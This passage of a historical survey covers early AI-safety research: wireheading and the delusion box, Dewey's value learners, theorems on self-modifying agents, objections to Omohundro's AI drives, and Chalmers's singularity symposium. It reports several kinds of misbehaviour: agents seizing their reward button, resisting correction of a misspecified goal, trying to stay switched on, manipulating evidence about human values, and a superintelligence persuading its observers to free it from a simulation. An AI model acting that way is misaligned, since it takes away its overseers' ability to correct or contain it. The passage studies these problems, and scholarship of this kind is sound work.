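Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed a different remedy, in which the agent's utility depends on the state of the world according to its learned model, instead of directly on its observations. The agent then gains nothing by falsifying an observation if its model shows that the world is unchanged. Omohundro had given similar advice in Memphis. He said that a chess robot told to maximise its win counter might just increase the number, whereas one with a goal about actual games would not. Hibbard's method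 requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replied that an agent without one would have simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Ring and Orseau won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for the delusion box paper and a companion paper on self-modification. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, published in 2020 at AAAI, a mainstream AI conference, cites their work for the claim that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward.

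### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey offered another solution to the reward problem at the same conference. A designer who wants an AI to serve people can't easily write down everything that people value. Training the AI with rewards removes the need to do so, but then the agent's goal is the reward itself. Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and uses its experience as evidence to find out.

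Let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations, up to the last moment the agent cares about. A reward maximiser chooses the action that makes this sum largest:

Σₕ P(*h* | past, action) × (total reward in *h*)

A value learner replaces the reward with an average over possible utility functions *U*:

Σₕ P(*h* | past, action) × Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

The first probability is the agent's forecast of what will happen. P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the correct utility function, given the history *h*. LessWrong's *Value Learning* describes Dewey's agent as a utility maximiser comparable to AIXI that weights possible utility functions by their probabilities. If the agent is certain of one function, the formula reduces to ordinary utility maximisation.

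Suppose a robot has to make someone a drink, and puts the probability that the person wants tea at 60 per cent and coffee at 40 per cent. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot can ask first, but the delay reduces the value of the right drink to 0.9. The person rewards the robot by pressing a button, which the robot could also seize and press itself.

| Action | Expected reward | Value learner's expected utility |
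|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Make coffee | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then make the right drink | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seize the button and make nothing | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the reward maximiser, which seizes the button, the value learner asks, because the answer lets it do well under either utility function and a reward without a drink is worth nothing under both. *Value learners and wireheading* explains why the agent can't cheat in the usual way. Its utility function changes through a rule for interpreting evidence, so overwriting a number in memory doesn't change what counts as a good outcome.

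P(*U* | *h*) is difficult to specify because somebody has to decide what counts as evidence about human values, such as how much the robot should infer from what people say and how much from what they do. Another problem arises when the robot can influence that evidence. If a leading question would make the person ask for whichever drink was quicker to make, the formula could favour asking it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some agents of this type have an incentive to influence the evidence in this way, and described an "indifferent" agent that doesn't.

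Before the conference, in April, Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of Dewey's draft to an internet newsgroup. Another member, Curt Welch, complained that Dewey was describing reinforcement-learning machines without mentioning the field that studied them, but accepted the draft's argument that a very intelligent reward maximiser would behave badly. The published paper addresses reinforcement learning directly and argues that it is the wrong tool for giving a machine human goals.

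### Which agents keep their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) used mathematics to test one of Omohundro's drives, examining when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its original goal. The four authors, including Hutter, were at the Australian National University, and they presented a shorter version at AGI-16. The work began at a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme of local research groups.

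In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its policy (its rule for selecting actions) or utility function for the next step. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's freedom to modify itself by letting it make any change at any time. If an agent with that much freedom leaves its goal unchanged, one with fewer options should too.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It earns up to 1 point of utility per step, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

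- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It makes the change, because every outcome will then look perfect.
- An ignorant agent judges by its current function but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now. It sees no difference between changing itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent judges by its current function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act. It does not make the change, because an agent that scores full marks for any move has no reason to win.

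If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, a perfect score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, and honest play that earns 0.6 a step is worth 6. The hedonistic agent compares 6 with 10 and uses the bug. The realistic agent expects its changed self to play carelessly and earn perhaps 0.1 a step by the original standard, so it compares 6 with about 1 and does not use the bug.

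The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function in the situations the agent reaches. Omohundro's drive therefore holds for an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. Hibbard had already proved part of this by showing that an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement would never change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues removed that restriction and showed that an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily still makes no harmful change.

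The theorem does not cover the delusion box. A realistic chess agent will not alter its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to make the program report wins. The authors also assumed that the agent knows what each modification would do, whereas a real agent would have to learn this.

Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they planned for the agent to learn its values by updating its initial utility function, it may modify itself to stop learning, because the values it would learn differ from its current ones. A standard way to make agents explore is to have them occasionally try actions that look worse, and a realistic agent might remove that behavior too.

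### MIRI's papers on self-reference

Everitt and colleagues assumed that an agent knows what its changed self will do. MIRI's researchers asked how an agent could learn what a successor at least as capable as itself will do. They published three papers on such questions at the AGI conferences of 2014 and 2015.

*Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, showed that simple designs for agents that reason by formal logic produce agents that either can't approve even obviously safe changes to themselves or can put off an important task forever. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015), by Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor, defined versions of AIXI that, unlike the original, can reason about environments containing agents as powerful as themselves. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible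 Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein, examined two ways for an agent to work out what would follow from an action it provably won't take, and found problems with both.

### Objections to the drives argument

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space of options it searches. A chess program compares chess moves, and pulling out a plug is not one of them. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was predicting the behaviour of much more powerful systems that can model the effects of their actions on themselves. The objection fits the ignorant agent well, since that agent has no drive to protect its goal because it does not consider how a change would affect its later actions. The dispute is therefore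 about whether people will build systems that do consider this.

Omohundro answered in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it's off, it should try to stay on. He added that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this. The sentence restates the inference clearly but doesn't address the objection that the machine wouldn't consider the off switch at all.

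Other critics point to goals that don't produce the drives. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro claimed only that the drives would appear in almost all systems, so a few counterexamples don't refute him, but they show that his argument depends on which goals designers choose. Nobody at the conferences had a way to measure how common each kind of goal would be.

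The appeal to expected utility does not show that consistency alone produces a drive for survival or resources. People have goals in the everyday sense without trying to maximise anything, and they usually stop when a result is good enough. Omohundro would reply that such an agent can lose resources to others and has reason to reform itself. But Everitt and colleagues noted that, when self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent follows that policy. By that standard, a machine that lets people switch it off is also a perfect utility maximiser. The drives arise only when an agent has a goal about lasting results in the world, but people would want a capable machine to achieve many goals of this kind.

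Omohundro discussed two ways that builders might try to stop a system from improving itself. If they blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build a separate agent to do the work, or add a new layer of software and change only that. This argument assumes that the system still aims to improve itself and that the aversion covers only one way of doing so. A designer who could specify the aversion correctly would avoid this problem, but Omohundro thought it hopeless to close every route one by one.

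Researchers who accepted the argument also wanted to make it more rigorous. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares described it as intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to give it a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Everitt's theorem had covered only the goal-preservation part.

### How builders of AGI received the work

Omohundro had expected people to accept the problem and start working on safe designs, but he recalled that some audience members at his early lectures stood up red in the face and screamed at him. He did not say how many of these lectures were at AGI conferences, so his account is weak evidence of how audiences there reacted.

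The organisers were fairly welcoming. They held a workshop on the implications of AI at the first conference and printed Omohundro's paper with the other papers. At AGI-12, Bostrom gave a keynote, "The Superintelligence Control Problem", and the roboticist David Hanson gave one on how to grow friendly AGI. AGI-12 registrants could also attend, for free, a separate conference on AGI risks that FHI held alongside it. The Singularity Institute sponsored a prize there for the best safety paper. The Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact* (2012) advertised the two conferences as a single event.

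But according to the joint announcement, AGI-12 was for technical talks and reports on progress towards AGI, while the other conference was for discussion of risks, benefits and social effects. At AGI-12, Hibbard's two safety papers appeared in a session called "Conceptual and Contextual Issues", after talks on measuring social intelligence, a language interface for robots and errors of judgement.

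## The singularity symposium in the Journal of Consciousness Studies, 2010 to 2012

David Chalmers brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to people who study the mind, a different audience from the aspiring AI builders who heard safety papers at the AGI conferences. Chalmers recalled that the idea had interested him since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He spoke about it at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and again in April 2010 at a large consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. The Tucson talk led to a journal article, 26 commentaries in two special issues, and a reply to the commentaries.

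### From the talk to the special issues

The conference programme, the Center for Consciousness Studies' *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2010), lists Chalmers's talk as a plenary keynote on 15 April. The organisers expected more than 700 participants from 45 countries. Chalmers co-chaired the programme committee, whose members included Anthony Freeman of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. These connections help to explain how a 59-page article on superintelligence came to appear in a journal about consciousness later that year, though they don't show that the journal lowered its standards for Chalmers.

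Uziel Awret guest-edited the special issues, which he had planned with Chalmers at the conference. The first issue came out in early 2012 as volume 19, numbers 1–2. The second, numbers 7–8, also contained Chalmers's 27-page reply.

The symposium had 26 commentaries, all listed in Chalmers's bibliography. The bibliography gives page numbers for 13 of them. Together with Awret's introduction, those 13 fill pages 7 to 214 of the first issue without a gap, so the other 13 belong to the second. Awret listed only 24 commentaries in his introduction, which he wrote before the second issue came out. His list lacks the papers by Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart. He also expected a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to appear in the first issue, but it appeared in the second.

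The 26 papers had 28 authors, among them nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. The others came from fields including economics, physics, neuroscience and psychiatry. Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute.

Awret did not report how many commentaries he had invited, how many were unsolicited, how many he rejected, or whether outside referees read them. Inclusion therefore shows that the guest editor wanted a paper, but not that specialists had checked it. Unlike an ordinary call for papers, invitations could bring in people who thought the whole subject misguided and would not otherwise have written about it. Some of the commentators already knew Chalmers's argument. He thanked Marcus Hutter, Drew McDermott and Shulman for comments in the target article, and all three then wrote commentaries.

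### The argument for superintelligence

Chalmers set out Good's argument in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

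1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

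Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Chalmers noted that a broader definition, covering anything that prevents superintelligence, would have made the conclusion almost empty.

Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting AI. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a system that behaves that way is AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone. He could therefore set aside the objection that a simulated brain might lack consciousness or understanding, because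 a machine that merely behaved like a superintelligence would still transform the world.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because programmers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers expected people either to reach AI by an extendible method or to find one soon afterward with the help of the AI they had built.

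The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Good's assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability, which Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis". If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

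Chalmers regarded diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in people's ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of intelligence, because Turing also built on other people's mathematics and engineering.

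Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to a singularity were motivational, because people or machines might choose not to create more intelligent successors. He had discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans), since that would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

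### Constraining an AI's values or its surroundings

Later in the article, Chalmers turned from whether superintelligence will arrive to how people could make a good outcome more likely. He divided precautions into internal constraints, on what an AI is like, and external constraints, on its relations with people.

The main internal constraint is on values. If the first AI+ is an emulated or enhanced human, it will probably keep that person's basic values, including their faults. Designers of other kinds of AI would have to supply the values. An AI designed to fulfil people's values might change those values to ones that are easier to fulfil, while one designed to value the same things as people might compete with them for those things. Programmers can write values directly into some designs, such as those with a utility function. They have less control over a system that learns or evolves,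 because they choose only its starting point, its training process and the behaviour they reward.

Chalmers argued that an AI++ could be disastrous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he wrote, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Yudkowsky had proposed that the first AI come with a proof that it and all its successors would stay benign. Chalmers thought this was optimistic to expect but an ideal worth aiming for. He also suggested making the first systems strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

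In this discussion, Chalmers mostly assumed that a system can have any values, however intelligent it is. He attributed that view to David Hume and contrasted it with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and more intelligent systems are also more rational, an intelligence explosion might produce machines morally better than people. People would also find it harder to set the machines' values in advance, since later machines might reject them as irrational. Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume but did not claim to have settled the matter.

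Chalmers proposed an external constraint on AI, which was to build it inside a simulated world from which it could not act directly on the real one. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" but argued that it was impossible, because people must observe the simulated world to learn anything from it, and what they observe affects them. A superintelligence that could talk to its observers would persuade them to release it. Even if people refused to communicate with it and kept information about themselves out of the simulation, the design of the simulated world would still offer clues about its designers. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but that a simulated world could be a useful precaution with earlier and weaker systems.

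Little of this was new to people who had followed the discussion outside universities. Chalmers referred readers to a web document by the Singularity Institute for a much longer treatment of values, and he also cited Omohundro. In his reply, he acknowledged that he had said least about how to manage an intelligence explosion and what it would be like. The original article's main contribution was to give philosophers a set of premises they could dispute one at a time.

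### Extendible methods and diminishing returns

McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked the step to AI++ by pointing out that a series of increases can continue forever and still approach a limit if each is much smaller than the last, as when each gain is half the one before. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by definition, because he counted a machine as the next in the series only if it exceeded its creator by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but a critic can still deny that machines could keep making steps of that size, and Chalmers accepted that the real issue was whether they could.

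McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. According to Awret, he held that progress in computer hardware comes from breakthroughs that nobody can predict, so even faster machines are not guaranteed. Chalmers replied that McDermott had misunderstood where the argument uses extendible methods. The argument needs them only for the step from AI to AI+, for which a small improvement is enough. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better methods. He added that speed alone might produce something close to AI++. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of leading scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any human, even if it reasoned no better than they did.

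This reply deals with the objection about extendible methods, but it makes the proportionality thesis more important. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on that thesis, though Awret's summaries suggest that at least one had come close. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander expected increases in intelligence to bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. Chalmers responded to Aleksander's other claims, that human-level AI is far off and that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge. To the second, he replied that people could copy a brain, or train or evolve a system, without fully understanding how it works.

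One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. If someone trained a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers, then by Good's reasoning there should be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested two reasons: it is unclear that anyone can train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different. One possible difference is that teaching can't remove the limits of a pupil's human brain, whereas a machine can be redesigned.

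Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, argued on mathematical grounds that the conclusion was impossible. He divided systems into classes by the problems they can solve in principle, and held that an ordinary computer can never create a system in a higher class than its own. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a higher class. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think people were near the top of it.

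### Whether evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce

Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument that evolution produced intelligence on Earth, so the process can't be extremely difficult. They noted that this evidence is subject to an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because someone has to exist to collect the evidence. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. In a large enough universe, some beings would find this even if intelligence arose on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Human existence may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it would be to repeat the process in a computer.

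How much this matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom discussed the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to it. Suppose intelligence seems equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve, and there will be 1,000 intelligent species of similar size if it is easy and only one if it is hard. Under this assumption, the existence of an observer favours the theory that it is easy by 1,000 to one, so the evolutionary argument recovers most of its force. But the assumption favours any theory with more observers, whatever else is wrong with it, which makes the assumption hard to accept without reservation.

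Octopuses provide evidence that avoids some of this difficulty. They evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans, and people would have been here to wonder about evolution even if they hadn't. A trait that evolved more than once is less likely to have depended on one very improbable event. Awret writes that Shulman and Bostrom combined such cases with arguments about probability and concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on a planet like Earth is not exceedingly improbable.

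Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and put more weight on emulation, partly because of this commentary and partly because the philosopher and cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had argued that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. By Chalmers's own account, emulation is not an extendible method, so if it is the main reason to expect AI, the step to AI+ depends more on the hope that emulated brains would help people find one that is.

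### What is supposed to explode

Several commentators accepted much of the argument but questioned what it showed. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting. He argued that intelligence was already growing through cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade, and that these alone would lead to AI++ given enough time. Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the timescale. At that rate, IQ would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might count as AI+ but would be far smaller than the difference between a human and a mouse.

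This reply is less effective against Hanson's wider point. In Awret's summary, Hanson agreed with all three premises but thought that expectations of near-term human-level AI rested more on long-run economic and historical trends than on Good's reasoning about machines that design machines. He also thought the right measure was what whole societies can do, not the intelligence of individual systems. If he was right, forecasters should study growth rates, and the intelligence of a single machine would matter much less than Good supposed.

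Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, argued for a speed explosion but held that the idea of an intelligence explosion would remain unclear without a better definition of intelligence. He also doubted that anyone would notice a speed explosion, because if every process in a simulated world became twice as fast, including its inhabitants' thoughts, the inhabitants would perceive no change. Chalmers thought that some processes would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. He agreed that it was hard to separate speed from intelligence, although his own article had treated them as independent. He suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then deciding which improvements to call gains in intelligence.

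The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will centre on human abilities and so distort what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

In the target article, Chalmers had already answered worries of this sort more fully by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He replaced it with any ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability. Programming is one candidate. If programs could write ever better programs, programming ability would explode, and so would any other ability that increased along with it. He thought that the ability to do science might well increase in this way, but that the capacity to be happy was less likely to. An explosion of programming ability could therefore occur without improving much that people value. The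 important question for AI risk is whether the ability to gain power over people would also increase, and none of the definitions of intelligence under discussion settles that.

### Proposals for dealing with the risk

Ben Goertzel, the co-founder of the AGI conferences, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI with powers of surveillance that would prevent anyone from building more advanced systems until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he argued that a safe guardian is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI. Preventing this would require enormous international coordination, which a single group could ruin by breaking away. The builders would also have to give a superhuman machine the right goals, which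 is the problem the AI Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve.

Hanson compared the conflict between people and machines to the conflict between old and young. Older generations also have reason to fear that younger ones will take what they own, and they protect themselves with laws and contracts. Hanson suggested that people could do the same with machines. Chalmers replied that a young person is not vastly more powerful than an old one. Much more capable machines might want nothing that people could offer and might see no reason to respect human law, and he noted that agreements between indigenous and invading societies had often failed to protect the weaker side. Contracts therefore can't replace the effort to get the machines' values right, because whether the contracts work depends on those values.

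Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, analysed how people might confine an AI and connected the question to older work on computer security.

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher, thought that people were probably doomed in any case. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that most beings like us live in simulations if advanced civilisations run many simulated worlds. Prinz reasoned that the superintelligent beings running our simulation would destroy us before we could build an AI++ that threatened them. Chalmers replied that they would probably run millions of simulations at once and leave them unobserved, as scientists do now, and would have little to fear from a world they weren't watching. Prinz also mentioned more ordinary threats to humanity, such as disease and weapons. Chalmers could accept these without changing his argument, because it already allowed for such defeaters.

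McDermott and Dennett doubted that the subject deserved much attention. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

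### Consciousness and survival

Dennett opened his commentary, "The Mystery of David Chalmers", by praising the target article as clear, forthright and remarkable. But he set its main subject aside almost at once and returned to a dispute he and Chalmers had been having since the 1990s. The blog post *Chalmers’ Singularity* (2012) reproduced the commentary's opening lines.

The dispute concerns uploading, the transfer of a brain's processes to a computer. Chalmers asked what would happen if engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that behaved identically. The person would still behave normally and say that nothing had changed. Chalmers found it implausible that consciousness would vanish when one tiny part was replaced, or fade away without the person noticing, and concluded that a complete upload would probably be conscious. Dennett thought this reasoning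 should have led Chalmers to give up his view that consciousness is a further fact that a complete physical description of a system leaves unexplained. Chalmers replied that the argument shows consciousness to be as hard to explain in a computer as in a brain.

Three other papers were mainly about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted it, partly because an upload could jump from a body in Australia to a computer in the United States without passing through the places in between, and they held that ordinary objects do not move like that. Chalmers offered Yale University as a counterexample, because it moved from one Connecticut town to another in the early eighteenth century and could have done so by decree, without travelling the distance between them. The question could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to be uploaded,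 but the answer has little bearing on how to control an AI.

### What the commentaries were about

Chalmers sorted the papers by subject in his reply. The table below merges some of his groups and counts each paper once, although several belong partly to more than one group. Susan Greenfield, for example, wrote both about whether AI is feasible and about the difficulty of uploading a brain that keeps changing.

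| Main subject | Papers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of AI or superintelligence | 12 | Igor Aleksander; Selmer Bringsjord; Susan Greenfield; Francis Heylighen; Pamela McCorduck; Drew McDermott; Chris Nunn; Arkady Plotnitsky; Jesse Prinz; Jürgen Schmidhuber; Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom; Frank Tipler |
| Risk and how to manage it | 3 | Ben Goertzel; Robin Hanson; Roman Yampolskiy |
| Consciousness | 3 | Richard Brown; Daniel Dennett; Ray Kurzweil |
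| Uploading and personal identity | 3 | Susan Blackmore; Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider; Barry Dainton |
| Other | 5 | Damien Broderick; Marcus Hutter; Murray Shanahan; Eric Steinhart; Burton Voorhees |

Only three of the 26 papers (12 per cent) were mainly about risk, compared with twelve (46 per cent) about feasibility. The "other" group includes papers on science fiction, theology and the character of superintelligent minds. In *Satori before singularity* (2012), Shanahan argued that an advanced AI might overcome the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object. The share on risk is small given that, according to the target article, a singularity could end the human race, but one would expect this in a journal that people read for the philosophy of mind.

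By Chalmers's count, about four papers endorsed the singularity as likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. The remaining paper, Brown's, was about whether a simulated person could be conscious. Of the seven firm sceptics, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged with the premises in detail, in his judgement. Chalmers was a party to the dispute, but on his account the symposium tested the argument less thoroughly than the number of papers suggests.

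### Uneven quality

The commentaries varied in ambition and ranged in length from Blackmore's four pages to Dainton's 44. They also differed in how much a reader had to accept to reach their conclusions, and the paper by Tipler, a mathematical physicist, required the most.

In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, Tipler tried to derive superintelligence from the laws of physics. He argued that if the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate, which would contradict quantum mechanics, so the universe must eventually collapse. To obey the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total disorder does not decrease, the collapse would have to follow a very particular course, and only intelligent beings could keep it there. Carbon-based life could not survive the heat, so artificial intelligence would have to exist by then.

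Chalmers wrote that he lacked the expertise to assess the physics but expected most physicists to question several of Tipler's main claims. He then showed that Tipler's conclusion does not follow even if the physics is right. The beings that steer the collapse could be natural life that isn't based on carbon, or they could be AIs no more intelligent than humans, in which case no intelligence explosion would be needed. The promise of "inevitable goodness" has just as little support. Awret reported Tipler's view that machines must be honest to do good science, but an honest machine could still take resources that people need to live.

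Like Tipler's paper, Shulman and Bostrom's contribution to the symposium drew large conclusions from general principles. But Shulman and Bostrom identified a specific error others might make, said which assumptions would avoid it, and gave Chalmers a reason to revise his argument. Tipler's paper gave him nothing comparable. Readers could not have told which paper was more reliable just from knowing that both appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

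Schmidhuber's commentary posed a milder version of the same problem. He told philosophers to stop discussing the singularity so abstractly because, he said, his own Gödel machines had already made substantial progress toward it. These are theoretical programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove the change is an improvement. Chalmers again lacked the expertise to judge the claim fully, but he noted that working versions lagged far behind the theory and that AI researchers had often made bold claims for their own methods. The symposium format required Chalmers to answer specialists in fields outside his own.

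### After the symposium

Chalmers ended his reply with the hope that the subject would continue to attract serious attention. Neither he nor Awret announced another call for papers on it, and the second issue completed the project they had planned in Tucson. Some commentators continued the debate in edited books. Steinhart, Schmidhuber and Hanson contributed to *The Singularity Hypothesis*, which also has a chapter on the intelligence explosion by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

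In 2016 Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, combined the two issues in a book, *The Singularity: Could artificial intelligence really out-think us and would we want it to?*, edited by Awret with a preface by Bryan Appleyard. The book made the debate easier to find, but its core was the target article, commentaries and reply that the journal had printed by 2012. There was still no further round of the symposium for new papers on AI risk.

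## The dispute over whether to publish in journals at all, 2011 to 2012

While Awret was gathering commentaries on Chalmers's article, people around the Singularity Institute were arguing, mostly in LessWrong posts and comments, about whether to write for journals at all. Luke Muehlhauser wrote several of the main posts and changed his mind more than once. In early 2011 he was a blogger who had quit an IT job because the institute had accepted him as a visiting fellow. By the end of the year he was its executive director.

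### The case for journals

Muehlhauser opened the argument with *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011). He wrote that the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, unlike almost every other research institute of its age. Yudkowsky's two chapters of 2008 had appeared in a book. Muehlhauser estimated that he had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, and thought that on the most important issues it still lagged behind Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001. He attributed this partly to the institute's failure to explain its ideas in language that academics used.

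One commenter doubted the explanation because *Time* magazine had mentioned Friendly AI, so any curious machine ethicist could have looked it up. Muehlhauser replied that academics always have more to read than they have time for, and use peer review to decide what to skip.

He gave five reasons for the institute to publish in journals:

- Many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would value the institute more highly.
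- Its views would look more credible and less like those of a cult.
- Staff could answer common questions, such as why programmers shouldn't just tell an AI to maximise human happiness, with a short article instead of dozens of linked blog posts.
- Able researchers who had never read Yudkowsky might make progress on Friendly AI.
- Critics would find mistakes.

Muehlhauser added the last reason after a reader suggested it. The reader thought it should be the main purpose of publishing anything.

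In a comment, Muehlhauser listed journals that might take the institute's work:

| Subject of the paper | Journals he suggested |
|---|---|
| Machine ethics, including Friendly AI | *IEEE Intelligent Systems*; *Minds and Machines*; *Ethics and Information Technology*; *AI & Society* |
| AGI | *AI Magazine*; *Artificial Intelligence*; *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*; *Cognitive Systems Research*; *IEEE Intelligent Systems*; *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*; *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*; *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*; *Topics in Cognitive Science* |
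| What superintelligence implies for moral theory | *Ethics*; *Utilitas*; *Philosophy and Public Affairs*; general philosophy journals such as *Mind* and *Nous* |
| New methods in decision theory | *Management Science*; *Decision Analysis* |

None of these journals specialised in AI risk. An author with four papers on the subject might have had to send them to journals in four different fields and learn the vocabulary of each. Muehlhauser advised newcomers to begin with less prestigious journals, find a co-author with an academic record if they could, and send a third draft to the philosophers whose work they discussed. He had never published in a philosophy journal and said he was passing on the advice of people who had.

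### What a journal would have required

As an example, Muehlhauser imagined helping Yudkowsky rewrite "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" for a journal. Yudkowsky had not meant the 2004 paper for journal publication. In it, he proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

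A journal would first expect the authors to connect the paper to earlier work. By 2004 there were about two dozen works on designing an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". The authors would have to cite these works and either adopt one of the existing names or argue for another.

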